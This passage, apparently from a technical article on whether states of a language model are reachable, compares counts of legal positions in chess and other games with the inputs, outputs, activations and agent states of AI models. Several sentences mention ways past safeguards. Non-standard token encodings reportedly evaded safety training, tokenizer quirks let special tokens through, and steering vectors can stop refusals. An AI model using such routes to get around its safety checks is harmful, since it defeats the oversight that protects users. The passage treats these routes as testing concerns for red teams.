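The comparison with chess understates the difficulty. In a game such as tic-tac-toe, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the visited set shrinks the search by merging them. A language model's state is its whole prefix, so "red then green" and "green then red" are different states and may have different continuations. Two runs from the same prompt are in the same state only if they have produced exactly the same tokens. The visited set therefore has nothing to merge, and the search remains a tree that grows by a factor of V at every step.

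A checker probably can't save work by treating many prefixes as one, because the model's internal calculations seem to differ for each prefix. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the list of numbers that a model computes at the last token and uses to predict the next one. They proved that, for standard architectures, different prompts give different lists with probability 1 over the random values the model has before training. They also compared the lists for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. Then they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose lists were closest together, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no match.

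The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ prefixes of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must produce the same list. A checker still couldn't safely merge those prefixes, because the list determines only the probabilities of the next token. Later tokens also depend on the numbers the model computed for earlier parts of the prefix, and those may differ.

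A checker could still group prefixes by behaviour. Two prompts with different internal numbers can produce the same answer, and a sound abstraction could treat them alike. Unlike the visited set in a game, though, such a grouping would need a proof that it accounts for everything each prefix in a group can lead to.

Histories do merge in one case. In the version that Zekri and colleagues analyse, a model with a full window drops its oldest token to make room for the next. With a window of three tokens, the sequences 011 and 111 both become 110 if the next token is 0. A realistic window fills far too late for this merging to help, and software that stops at the length limit never drops a token.

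### One prompt, several answers

At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so each prefix should have exactly one successor and each prompt exactly one response. In practice, the same prompt often produces different responses. In an experiment described in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different responses. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

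The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The response to one user can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

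The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two responses diverged at that token. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often this happens in three small open-weight models. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, the two runs were on different tokens for 25% of inputs. Khatri saw no differences with 32-bit numbers.

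For a model checker, this means that the prefix isn't quite the whole state, because the batch size and the hardware also affect the next token. One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines did so, all 1,000 responses were identical, though in a separate speed test the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, a fixed order works only while the hardware and software stay the same, and real services often mix several kinds of both. The alternative is to count every token that rounding could push into first place as a possible successor. That adds branches to the tree, but it is sound as long as the margin used to define a near-tie is at least as large as the rounding error.

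## Legal positions and all configurations in games

Chess has far too many reachable positions for a model checker to visit, but researchers have estimated their number to within about 1%. They drew positions at random from a larger set that contains every reachable one, and worked out which could occur in a game. The fraction of sampled positions that are reachable depends on the choice of that larger set.

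### Three ways to count chess configurations

*An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* (Gourion, 2022) distinguishes diagrams from positions. A *diagram* is the contents of the 64 squares, and a *position* also includes whose turn it is and which special moves (castling and en passant captures) are available. A position is *legal*, or reachable, if a valid game can lead to it from the usual start.

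The rules of chess don't list illegal positions. One of Gourion's illegal diagrams looks like an ordinary opening, except that White has pawns on g2, h2 and h3. White's pawns start on the second rank and never move backwards, so the pawns on g2 and h2 haven't moved. The pawn on h3 could only have come from g2 or h2, but the pawns that started on those squares are still there. The chess programmer Peter Österlund (2022), in *On the number of chess positions*, notes that no rule forbids the mirror image of this pattern. It can't occur because of where the pieces start and how they move.

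Each square on a chessboard is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are 13⁶⁴ diagrams, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, including one with a white king on every square. If each side must have exactly one king, at most 64² × 11⁶² diagrams remain, or about 1.5 × 10⁶⁸. The computer scientist John Tromp also excluded, for example, positions with more promoted pawns than the captures so far could have made possible. This left about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ positions, which include every legal one.

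All three are *candidate sets*. A candidate set is one that we can count and that we know contains every reachable state, usually along with many unreachable configurations. The number of legal positions, about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴, is the same in each row of this table:

| Candidate set | Size | Legal share |
|---|---|---|
| Any square may hold anything | 2 × 10⁷¹ | about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| One king a side | 1.5 × 10⁶⁸ | about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
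| Tromp's set | 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.5% |

(The first two rows count diagrams. Including whose turn it is would double those sets and halve their legal shares.)

When all 32 chess pieces are still on the board, the way pawns move excludes all but about one in ten million candidate pawn arrangements. Sixteen pawns can stand on the 48 squares open to them in about 29 quadrillion ways. But if there have been no captures, every pawn is still on its original file. Each file has one white pawn and one black pawn, and the white one must be nearer White's side because neither can jump over the other. That leaves 15 ways to place two pawns on a file's six squares, and 15⁸ ways for the whole board, which Gourion gives as about 2.6 billion.

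### Two million random positions

Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, a thread on a chess programming forum, describes how he and Österlund got from the candidate set to an estimate:

1. **Number every candidate.** The program must be able to turn any number into its position. For the nine configurations of the two traffic lights, you could number the colours 0 for red, 1 for green and 2 for amber, and divide the configuration's number by 3. The quotient gives the first light and the remainder the second, so number 5 means green–amber. Tromp's program chains together 14 numbering schemes, which settle matters such as whose turn it is, how many pieces each side has and where the pawns stand.
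2. **Draw numbers at random, each equally likely.** Tromp drew 2 million, in two batches of a million.
3. **Decide whether each position is legal.** Quick checks eliminated all but 190,447. For each of the rest, the project looked for either a *proof game*, which is a legal game ending in that position, or a proof that no such game exists. Österlund's chess program Texel did most of this work. It came to 112,754 legal positions.
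4. **Scale up.** The legal share of the sample was 5.64%. Some positions have more than one number, which makes them more likely to come up, so Tromp gave a position with two numbers half the weight, and so on. This brought the share down to 5.53%. Multiplying by the size of the candidate set gives (4.82 ± 0.03) × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, with 95% confidence.

A procedure like the one in step 3, which decides whether a given configuration is reachable, is a *membership test*.

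The draw has to be uniform, but simple methods can bias it. Suppose you place two kings by choosing a random square for the white king and then a random permitted square for the black one. Kings may not stand next to each other, so a white king on a1 leaves 60 squares for the black king, while one on c3 leaves only 55. A uniform sample would therefore have the white king on a1 slightly more often than on c3, but this method makes the two equally likely. With 32 pieces such biases compound, and Tromp points out that there is no good way to tell how large the resulting error is.

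In the same thread, Graham Laight (2025) proposed doing without a sample by listing every way a position can be illegal, working out the probability of each, and combining the probabilities. Tromp replied that such a list is practically impossible to write, since proving a single position illegal can take pages of reasoning. The probabilities would also be hard to combine, because the reasons aren't independent.

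Sampling from the loosest candidate set would have failed. Only one in about 4 × 10²⁶ of its 2 × 10⁷¹ diagrams is legal, so a sample of 2 million would almost certainly have contained none. An empty sample of that size would be unsurprising whether there were no legal positions or 10⁶⁵ of them. Tromp's sample was informative because he had already removed nearly all the illegal positions by reasoning about the rules.

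### Mistakes in the membership test

Anyone can check a proof game by replaying it, but a proof of impossibility may overlook something. In *On the number of chess positions*, Tromp (2021) reviewed his impossibility proofs for an earlier sample of 10,000 candidates and found five positions that were legal after all. He offered $64 for a proof game for any of the remaining 381. He later found a bug that had made the quick checks reject some legal positions. Fixing it returned 170 candidates from the first batch of a million to the list for further analysis.

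The most serious mistake was in how Tromp corrected for positions with several numbers. He first divided by the average count of numbers per legal position, but Österlund pointed out that he should instead average the reciprocals of each position's count. The estimate from the first million went from (4.676 ± 0.037) × 10⁴⁴ to (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10⁴⁴, almost entirely because of this correction. That shift is about three times the original margin of error, which covered only random sampling error and not mistakes in the method.

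Ten times the precision would require a hundred times as many positions. Österlund estimated that generating 100 million would take a couple of hours, but analysing them would take about 100 days on his 24-core computer. Texel would also leave around 6,500 of them unresolved, and people would have to find a proof game or an impossibility proof for each.

### Minishogi

*Estimating the number of reachable positions in Minishogi* (Ishii and Tanaka, 2024) applied Tromp's method to Minishogi, a Japanese relative of chess played on a 5 × 5 board. Earlier work had shown only that the number of reachable positions was between 4.59 × 10¹² and 1.95 × 10¹⁹.

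Checking whether a position is reachable is simpler in minishogi than in chess because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. From the start of the game, the players can capture everything except the two kings. If the kings are far enough apart, the players can then divide the captured pieces between themselves in any way without changing where the kings stand. So the program works backwards from a position one move at a time, preferring earlier positions with fewer pieces on the board, and can stop at a board with only two well-separated kings instead of continuing to the start of the game. The original position is reachable if the program finds such a board, and unreachable if it runs out of earlier positions first.

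The candidate set had 1.6 × 10¹⁹ positions, and the program drew 100 million of them:

| Check | Positions left |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 100,000,000 |
| Drop one of each mirror-image pair | 96,774,076 |
| Pawns only where the rules allow them | 77,795,825 |
| Opponent not in check on the player's own turn | 21,506,911 |
| Search backwards reaches two lone kings | 14,849,198 |

The final share of 14.8% gives an estimate of 2.38 × 10¹⁸ reachable positions, counting mirror images once and including only positions where it is the first player's turn.

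The last check rejected about 6.66 million positions that had passed all the others. Nearly all of these had no possible previous move, usually because two pieces were checking the king at once in a way that no single move could have caused. The other 6,895 had at least one, and the program could trace one of these positions back eight moves (counting each player's moves separately) before it ran out of possibilities. Ishii and Tanaka suspect that other unreachable positions can be traced back further. A position can therefore be unreachable from the start of the game even if a series of legal moves leads to it.

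A test that accepted every position with a possible previous move would wrongly accept 6,895 positions, only 0.05% of all the positions it accepted. These errors would hardly affect a count, but any one of them could cause a false alarm in a check of a safety property.

### Puzzles with an exact test

Go has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, vastly more than chess, yet *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) counts them exactly. This is possible because legality can be checked from the board alone. Every connected group of stones must touch an empty point, and about 1% of the 3³⁶¹ configurations pass this test.

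The 15-puzzle also has an exact, though less obvious, test for whether an arrangement can be solved. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles in a 4 × 4 frame, and the player slides tiles into the one empty square to put them in order. There are 16! arrangements, about 21 trillion, and sliding can turn exactly half of them into the solved one. In *Group Theory in School Mathematics?*, Torma and Waldhauser (2026) explain how to tell which half an arrangement belongs to.

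If we treat the empty square as a sixteenth tile and draw an arrow from each tile to the tile now in its proper place, the arrows form closed loops. A tile already in its place forms a loop by itself. Each slide swaps a tile with the empty square, which either joins two loops or splits one, so the number of loops changes by one. If we also colour the board like a chessboard, with the bottom-right square black, each slide moves the empty square to the other colour. The solved puzzle has 16 loops and its empty square is on black, so in every reachable arrangement the number of loops is even when the empty square is on black and odd when it is on white.

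Swapping only tiles 14 and 15 in the solved puzzle leaves the empty square on black but makes 15 loops, so no sequence of slides can produce that arrangement. That arrangement caused a craze after the puzzle went on sale in 1879, because players who started from an unsolvable arrangement could still put the first 13 tiles in order and assume they had made a mistake near the end. After a 45-minute lesson, about two-thirds of 313 schoolchildren could draw the loops for a new arrangement and correctly decide whether it was solvable.

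The rule about loops and colours is an inductive invariant, like "i ≥ 0" in the counter program. By itself, an invariant can only rule arrangements out. In the first part of an 1879 paper, W. Johnson proved that half the arrangements are unreachable, and in the second part, W. E. Story proved that the other half are all reachable (Karpman and Roldán, 2022, *Parity Property of Hexagonal Sliding Puzzles*). Story's proof made the invariant an exact test of whether an arrangement is reachable.

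Some sliding puzzles have no result like Story's. Karpman and Roldán studied parallelogram-shaped boards with hexagonal tiles and two holes. A similar parity rule holds there, but tiles can get stuck in the corners. On a 3 × 4 board, the arrangements in which at least one tile can move form 180 separate groups instead of two, and no sequence of slides leads from one group to another. The parity rule therefore excludes some arrangements as unreachable from a given start, but doesn't show that the rest can be reached.

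For Rubik's Cube, Bonzio, Loi and Peruzzi (2016), in *The first law of cubology for the Rubik's Revenge*, state an exact test due to Bandelow. Someone who takes a cube apart and puts it back together at random can produce about 5.2 × 10²⁰ assemblies. One in twelve is solvable, because a solvable cube must meet three conditions:

- The arrangements of the corners and the edges are both even or both odd, meaning that each takes an even number of swaps to produce or each takes an odd number. A quarter turn moves four corners and four edges in a cycle, which takes three swaps each, so both always change together. Half of all assemblies meet this condition.
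- The twists of the corners add up to a whole number of full turns, which is true of a third.
- The number of flipped edges is even, which is true of half.

Multiplying ½ × ⅓ × ½ gives 1/12, so one assembly in 12 is solvable, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ in total. For the larger 4 × 4 × 4 cube, the solvable fraction also depends heavily on which assemblies are counted. Bonzio and colleagues calculate that one random assembly in 12,288 would be solvable if every edge piece could be inserted either way round. The mechanism of the cube sold in shops prevents this, so only the condition on corner twists remains, and one assembly in three is solvable.

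### Pockets of chess positions

An exact count of reachable positions would not show how easily play can get from one to another. To study this, Atashpendar, Schilling and Voigtmann (2016), in *Sequencing chess*, played random legal moves and picked pairs of positions from between 5 and 50 moves into the game, again counting each player's moves separately. They then used a sampling method from statistical physics to look for a sequence of legal moves from one position to the other. The path lengths clustered around 20 moves, with a smaller cluster around 45.

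They concluded from this that chess positions form pockets, with short paths inside each pocket and only a few, long paths between them. This is probably because pawns can't move backwards, so a game with one pawn structure can't switch to a very different one. Pairs of positions from games with different openings were indeed further apart than pairs from games with similar openings.

The pockets are inferred from the two clusters, and the method doesn't always find the shortest path. When a chess player checked some of the paths by hand, the error was about 10%, rising to 20% for the longer ones, which is too small to explain the gap between 20 and 45. The study's estimate of the number of reachable positions, about 10⁴⁷, is less reliable because it is larger than Tromp's entire candidate set.

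Atashpendar and colleagues also drew positions from a database of about two million human games. These positions were closer together, typically 18 moves apart, and occupied small parts of some pockets while leaving most empty. A typical middle-game position allows about 35 legal moves, but the number of different positions in the database barely grew from one move to the next. Testing a property only on positions from expert games would therefore miss most of the reachable space, however many games were used.

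A uniform sample has the opposite weakness. Many positions in Tromp's sample have several extra rooks and knights and look nothing like a real game, while common endgames are missing. Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* counts about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight or fewer pieces. The count uses a looser definition of "legal", because checking whether each position is truly reachable would take too much computation, and it treats up to 16 equivalent positions as one. Even after allowing for both differences, these endgames make up less than one in 10²⁶ of all legal positions. Players often reach them, but a uniform sample of 2 million positions would almost certainly contain none.

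One forum member suggested counting only the "plausible" positions. Tromp thought any definition of the word would be arbitrary, and would leave out some positions from real games while including many that would never occur.

### Properties outside the sample

Tromp's estimate gives the size of the space, but it doesn't show whether the legal positions outside his sample have a given property. For instance, it doesn't show the maximum number of moves a player can have in one position. In 1964 the chess composer Nenad Petrović published a reachable position with 218. *Why a reachable position can have at most 218 playable moves*, a post on the chess site Lichess, proves that no reachable position has more.

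The proof uses optimisation software to search a looser version of chess, in which a piece can be, for example, 27% on one square and 73% on others. It doesn't visit every position or sample them. The program fills in the board piece by piece, calculating at each stage the largest number of moves that any completed board could allow, and discards the board if that number is too low to break the record. Every reachable position that could break the record also exists in the looser version, so a limit that holds there also holds for real chess. The same reasoning makes an abstraction sound.

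The software took about six and a half hours to find some 40,000 positions with 218 moves and rule out any with more. These make up about one in 10⁴⁰ legal positions, so Tromp's sample had practically no chance of including one. The looser version still had to exclude enough unreachable positions for the proof to work, because some of them allow as many as 288 moves.

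## What counts as reachable for a language model

Tromp could estimate the number of legal chess positions because he could sample from a set of candidate positions and test whether each one was legal. To do the same for a language model, we first have to decide whether the configurations are the model's inputs, its outputs, or the numbers it computes in between. The gap between possible and reachable configurations is different in each case.

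### Inputs that text can produce

A model's input is a list of tokens, so the broadest definition of reachable includes every sequence of tokens from the vocabulary that fits in the context window. Text can't produce all of these sequences. The *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens, usually uses *byte-pair encoding*. It starts with individual characters or bytes and applies a fixed, ordered list of merge rules, each joining two neighbouring tokens into a longer one. The same text therefore always gives the same tokens, called its *standard encoding*.

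Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "a", "b" and "ab", and one merge rule, which joins "a" to a following "b". Text can produce eight of the nine two-token sequences. The exception is "a" then "b", because the tokenizer turns that text into the single token "ab". The share of sequences that text can produce falls as they get longer, to 30% at ten tokens and about 1 in 700,000 at 100 tokens.

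Vieira, Liu and colleagues point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) that real tokenizers show the same exponential decline. Even the short text "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible encodings, and only one is standard. Their exact test for whether a token sequence is standard is to turn it back into text, encode that text again, and see whether the same tokens come out. A computer can run this test almost instantly, unlike the test for legal chess positions.

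The test excludes many token sequences but no texts, because every text keeps its standard encoding. The excluded sequences are only alternative encodings of texts that anyone can type.

Using the test to prune a search can also discard prefixes that should be kept. Most tokenizers first divide the text into chunks, roughly words and punctuation, and never merge across a boundary. If a text ends in "Hi," and two line breaks, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the line breaks as one token, but if a letter follows them, it encodes them as two. A prefix that ends in two separate line-break tokens therefore fails the test, but passes once the next word is added. A search that dropped the prefix would miss every text that continues from it. This can't happen without the division into chunks, as Vieira and colleagues prove for byte-pair encoding and *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation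 in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) proves for two other common methods.

### Tokens that no text can produce

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary are unreachable, meaning that no text contains them in its standard encoding. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested tokens one at a time and found over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R. Such tokens usually come from configuration errors or from conflicts between learned tokens and manually added ones. In the open model OLMo, they found more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, though many seemed to have occurred in the training data. They traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software. So updating a library can make a token unreachable even if the model does not change.

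Land and Bartolo were mainly interested in *under-trained* tokens, which text can produce but which rarely or never appeared in the model's training. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". These tokens typically make up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary and can make a model produce garbled or invented text. If the model accepts only text, a tester can leave out tokens that no text produces, but leaving out under-trained tokens would be a mistake because a user can type them.

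Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* why the one-token test works. Merges depend only on neighbouring tokens, so if merging produces a token anywhere in a longer text, the same merges would also build it from its own characters alone. If encoding those characters alone gives something else, no text can produce the token by merging. A token that passes the test may still be unreachable, because the division of text into chunks might always split it.

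Llama 3's tokenizer skips merging when a whole chunk matches a vocabulary entry, so it can also produce some tokens that merging can't. Setting these aside, Purason and colleagues tested adapting a tokenizer to a new language by adding tokens from a separately trained one. When they added 32,000 tokens to Llama 3's vocabulary this way, merging could not produce about 10% of them. For example, if a tokenizer already builds "information" from "inform" and "ation", adding "infor" and "mation" has no effect on that word.

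### What the interface lets through

A chat service inserts the user's text into a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, often with the developer's instructions at the front. The inputs that the interface can produce are therefore a different set again, because they all follow the template's pattern and contain special tokens that may be impossible to produce from ordinary text.

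How reliably that pattern holds depends on the software. Some services filter out markers that a user types, so they can't be reached from the text box, but Land and Bartolo note that some tokenizers accept them as ordinary input. They also found a less obvious route in StarCoder2, a code-writing model. Its vocabulary lacked one of the bytes used to encode text, and the tokenizer replaced that byte with the end-of-document marker.

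Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the template and the tokenizer and supply any token sequence. Non-standard encodings are then reachable, and models can handle them despite not being trained on them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models randomly chosen encodings of the questions in 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%.

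Those tests were mostly in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the comparison in 27 languages and found that performance fell by an average of about 10% for Gemma-3-12B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. They also cite earlier work in which non-standard encodings of the same text got past a model's safety training. A red team that tests an open-weight model only by typing therefore misses reachable inputs that can change the result.

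### Outputs with positive probability

A language model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*, which takes the exponential of each score. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability after every prefix. In exact arithmetic, every possible output string is therefore reachable from every prompt when the model is sampled at any temperature above 0.

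"Can the model ever output this?" then has the same answer for a recipe for soup, a recipe for a nerve agent and a page of random punctuation. But a particular 100-token string whose tokens each have probability 1 in 100,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and nobody will ever see it. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) therefore defines reachability with a threshold: a response counts only if its probability is at least some stated value. This makes the question meaningful, but the answer now depends on a number that somebody has to choose. (Computers do round very small probabilities to zero. With 32-bit numbers this happens when a token's score is about 104 below the highest one, but a boundary created by rounding is nothing to rely on.)

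Most services restore a real boundary by *truncation*, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Here is the effect on the three words that could follow "The light turned":

| Setting | red | green | amber |
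|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p with p = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |

Temperature alone never removes a token, but it can change which tokens top-p removes. At temperature 2, "red" has a probability of 0.47, below the top-p threshold of 0.5, so "green" becomes reachable again.

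Operators truncate the sampling distribution to improve the writing, not to make the model safer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it.

Truncation also removes many reasonable words. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written stories, encyclopaedia articles and news reports through five open models and checked whether truncation would have kept each token the writer chose. Top-k with k = 10 cut about 18% of them. Top-k with k = 50 and top-p with p = 0.9 each cut about 8%. They point out that changing the sampling rule changes what is reachable without changing the model. A claim that a model "cannot" produce some output therefore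 has to name the sampling settings, and it no longer holds if users can change them.

Even with fixed settings, the boundary excludes specific strings rather than meanings. With k = 2, the model can't continue "The light turned" with "amber", but it may be able to write "The light turned red after it had been amber", because the token ranking changes with the prefix. Rounding can also swap two nearly tied tokens across the cut-off, just as it can change which token ranks first. Setting k = 50 still allows about 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ different 100-token responses.

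All this concerns a single prompt, but a user who can choose the prompt may easily get an output that is out of reach from another. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the reachable outputs of a model at temperature 0 as those that some added prompt makes it produce. Each prompt then has one response, so an output is either reachable or not, but there are so many possible prompts that the paper limits them to a fixed number of tokens in its experiments.

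### Activations that no prompt produces

At each token position in each of its layers, a language model computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. A researcher with access to the model can change them directly. In *activation steering*, the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to the activations while the model runs. One vector might make the model answer in German, and another might make it stop refusing requests. If steering produces bad behaviour, that does not show that some prompt would produce it too.

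A procedure from Nikolaou and colleagues can test whether any prompt produces a given set of activations. They proved that different prompts almost surely give different activations, and used this result to recover a prompt one token at a time. The procedure tries vocabulary entries in the first position until one reproduces the activations there, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. If no token matches at some position, no prompt produced those activations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a prompt of 20 tokens, this takes at most 2 million tries, compared with 10¹⁰⁰ to try every possible prompt.

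The procedure needs the activations at every position and relies on different prompts producing different activations. Heavy rounding can make those activations identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no two prompts with the same activations in full precision or with 8-bit rounding, but found some such pairs in the deepest layers with 4-bit rounding.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt. A context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random vectors and the usual kind, made by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average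 on another. Someone could design a vector to reach a prompt's activations at one token, but the match would almost surely fail at the next.

They also ran the recovery procedure on three small models, with two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model's response to it showed no effect of steering.

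The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits what a red team can conclude from it. A prompt whose activations differed from the steered ones in the twentieth decimal place would not count as a match, although the model would almost certainly respond the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches as an open question. Safety depends on the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether prompts can reproduce steered behaviour is mixed. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, found that added text alone could reproduce the effect of an "answer in German" vector almost perfectly.

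Other work suggests that ordinary steering does take models far from their natural states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) found that effective steering vectors were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. Vectors of natural size did almost nothing. This may be because later layers pull slightly disturbed activations back towards natural ones, as *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports. A small change would then fade, while a large one could move the activations into a different natural region. If so, a state that no prompt produces in one layer might end up close to a reachable state a few layers later.

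The steering method also matters. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods don't change activations the way prompts do. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that outputs look more natural when steering follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie instead of a straight line.

A failure under steering is like a collision at the crossroads after a technician has started the lights with both directions green. The danger is real wherever someone can do that, and anyone can steer an open-weight model, but the collision doesn't show that the lights could reach that state by themselves. For a service that accepts only text, a steering result is a reason to look for a prompt with the same effect, and only finding one shows that the failure is reachable.

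### Agents and their surroundings

An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, edit files or send messages. Its prefix is only part of its state, because two runs with identical prefixes can diverge at the next step if a file contains different text. The state also includes every file, database and stored memory that the agent can read, and any outside service whose replies it will see. Ten files with two possible versions each multiply the number of configurations by 1,024. If the agent can read the public internet, nobody can record its full state.

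Agents are easier to check than conversations in one respect, because their states can merge. Two conversations with different prefixes never reach the same state, but many agents start each session with a fresh prompt and keep only a memory file. If two past sessions left the same memory and the same files, and nothing else has changed, the agent is in the same state after both, so a checker that keeps a set of visited states could count them as one.

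In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) come close to a workable definition for conversations. They treat the model's latest reply, which can depend on everything said before it, as the state at each turn. They sort these replies into a fixed number of categories, such as levels of formality, then draw prompts at random and record which categories turn up. If a category has probability p or more, the chance that m independent trials all miss it is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N categories, the chance of missing at least one such category is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. For ten categories and p = 1%, 528 trials bring this bound below 5%.

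In an example with five-turn conversations, *Controllable AI* (2026) certifies part of the formality scale as not reachable for Gemma3-4B. "Not reachable" here means that replies in that part of the scale have a probability below p when prompts are drawn from the chosen distribution. This helps a designer judge whether ordinary users can get a formal answer, but it doesn't protect against a user who picks a prompt that the distribution almost never produces.

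### How far the comparison with games holds

The comparison is useful because it makes a tester name a candidate set and a membership test. Doing so shows how different the boundaries are:

| Candidate set | Membership test | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| All token sequences as input | Decode, encode again, compare | Duplicate encodings of texts that anyone can type |
| All responses to one prompt | Apply the truncation rule at each token | Responses containing a cut token, under those settings |
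| All lists of activations | Try every token at each position | Activations that no prompt produces exactly |
| All texts that someone might send | None | Nothing |

The comparison fails in the last row. The rules of chess exclude most arrangements of the pieces, and no player can set up an illegal position in the middle of a game. An open text box has hardly any such rules. Many modern tokenizers break an unfamiliar character into bytes, each with its own token, so they can encode any input. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) notes that a tokenizer of this kind can never mark a character as unknown. When TinyLlama's tokenizer encoded text in the Indian script Odia, 93.6% of the tokens carried no meaning, but the model still accepted every character. Practically any text up to the length limit is therefore reachable.

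No procedure can decide whether people will ever send a given prompt, so testers cannot limit their count to the prompts that people will actually send. A log can show that somebody has sent a prompt, just as a proof game shows that a chess position is legal. But while some chess positions can be proved illegal, nobody can prove that a prompt will never be sent, because one that nobody has sent in five years may arrive tomorrow. Knowing that a prompt is unlikely helps testers estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use, but an attacker can still choose that prompt.

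Designers can avoid this problem by not giving users a text box. Suppose a benefits office offers a form with five questions and four possible answers to each. The form can produce only 4⁵ = 1,024 prompts. If the model runs at temperature 0 with a fixed order of arithmetic, a tester can read every response it will give, which is an exhaustive check like a model checker's. Fixed templates also allow this if every blank takes its value from a short list. Adding a single 100-character free-text box creates too many possible prompts to check. For agents, permissions can make some actions unreachable. If an agent's account can't delete files, no output can delete one through that account, whatever the prompt.

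*Constrained decoding* restricts the output instead. Before each token, the software gives zero probability to every token that would break a rule. Vieira and colleagues used it to stop models from producing non-standard encodings. Their fast version of the membership test ignored the division into chunks, so it sometimes ruled out standard text. They added a list of exceptions, which occasionally let a non-standard sequence through.

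Constraints also change how often the remaining responses occur. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with A or B, and that 10% of the responses beginning with A obey the rule, while all of those beginning with B do. If the software generated whole responses and discarded those that broke the rule, about 9% of the rest would begin with A. If it instead blocks forbidden tokens one at a time, 50% will begin with A, because the choice of first token doesn't take into account how many of the possible continuations break the rule. A response that was rare in tests of the unconstrained model can therefore become common, so the red team has to test the constrained system.

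Restricting a model's output guarantees some properties but not others. A model that can only answer "approve" or "refuse" will never print a recipe for a nerve agent, and no testing is needed to establish that. Whether it ever approves an unqualified applicant also depends on the input. If applicants can attach a personal statement in their own words, limiting the output to two words does not help rule out a wrong approval.

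## Enumerating what a language model can say or do

Nobody can enumerate everything a language model might do when users can type anything. Enumeration becomes possible when a tester limits the setup in advance. For example, the tester can put the model in a small simulated world and visit every situation its choices can lead to, or fix a single prompt and follow the possible responses token by token.

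### Computing a probability instead of a yes or no

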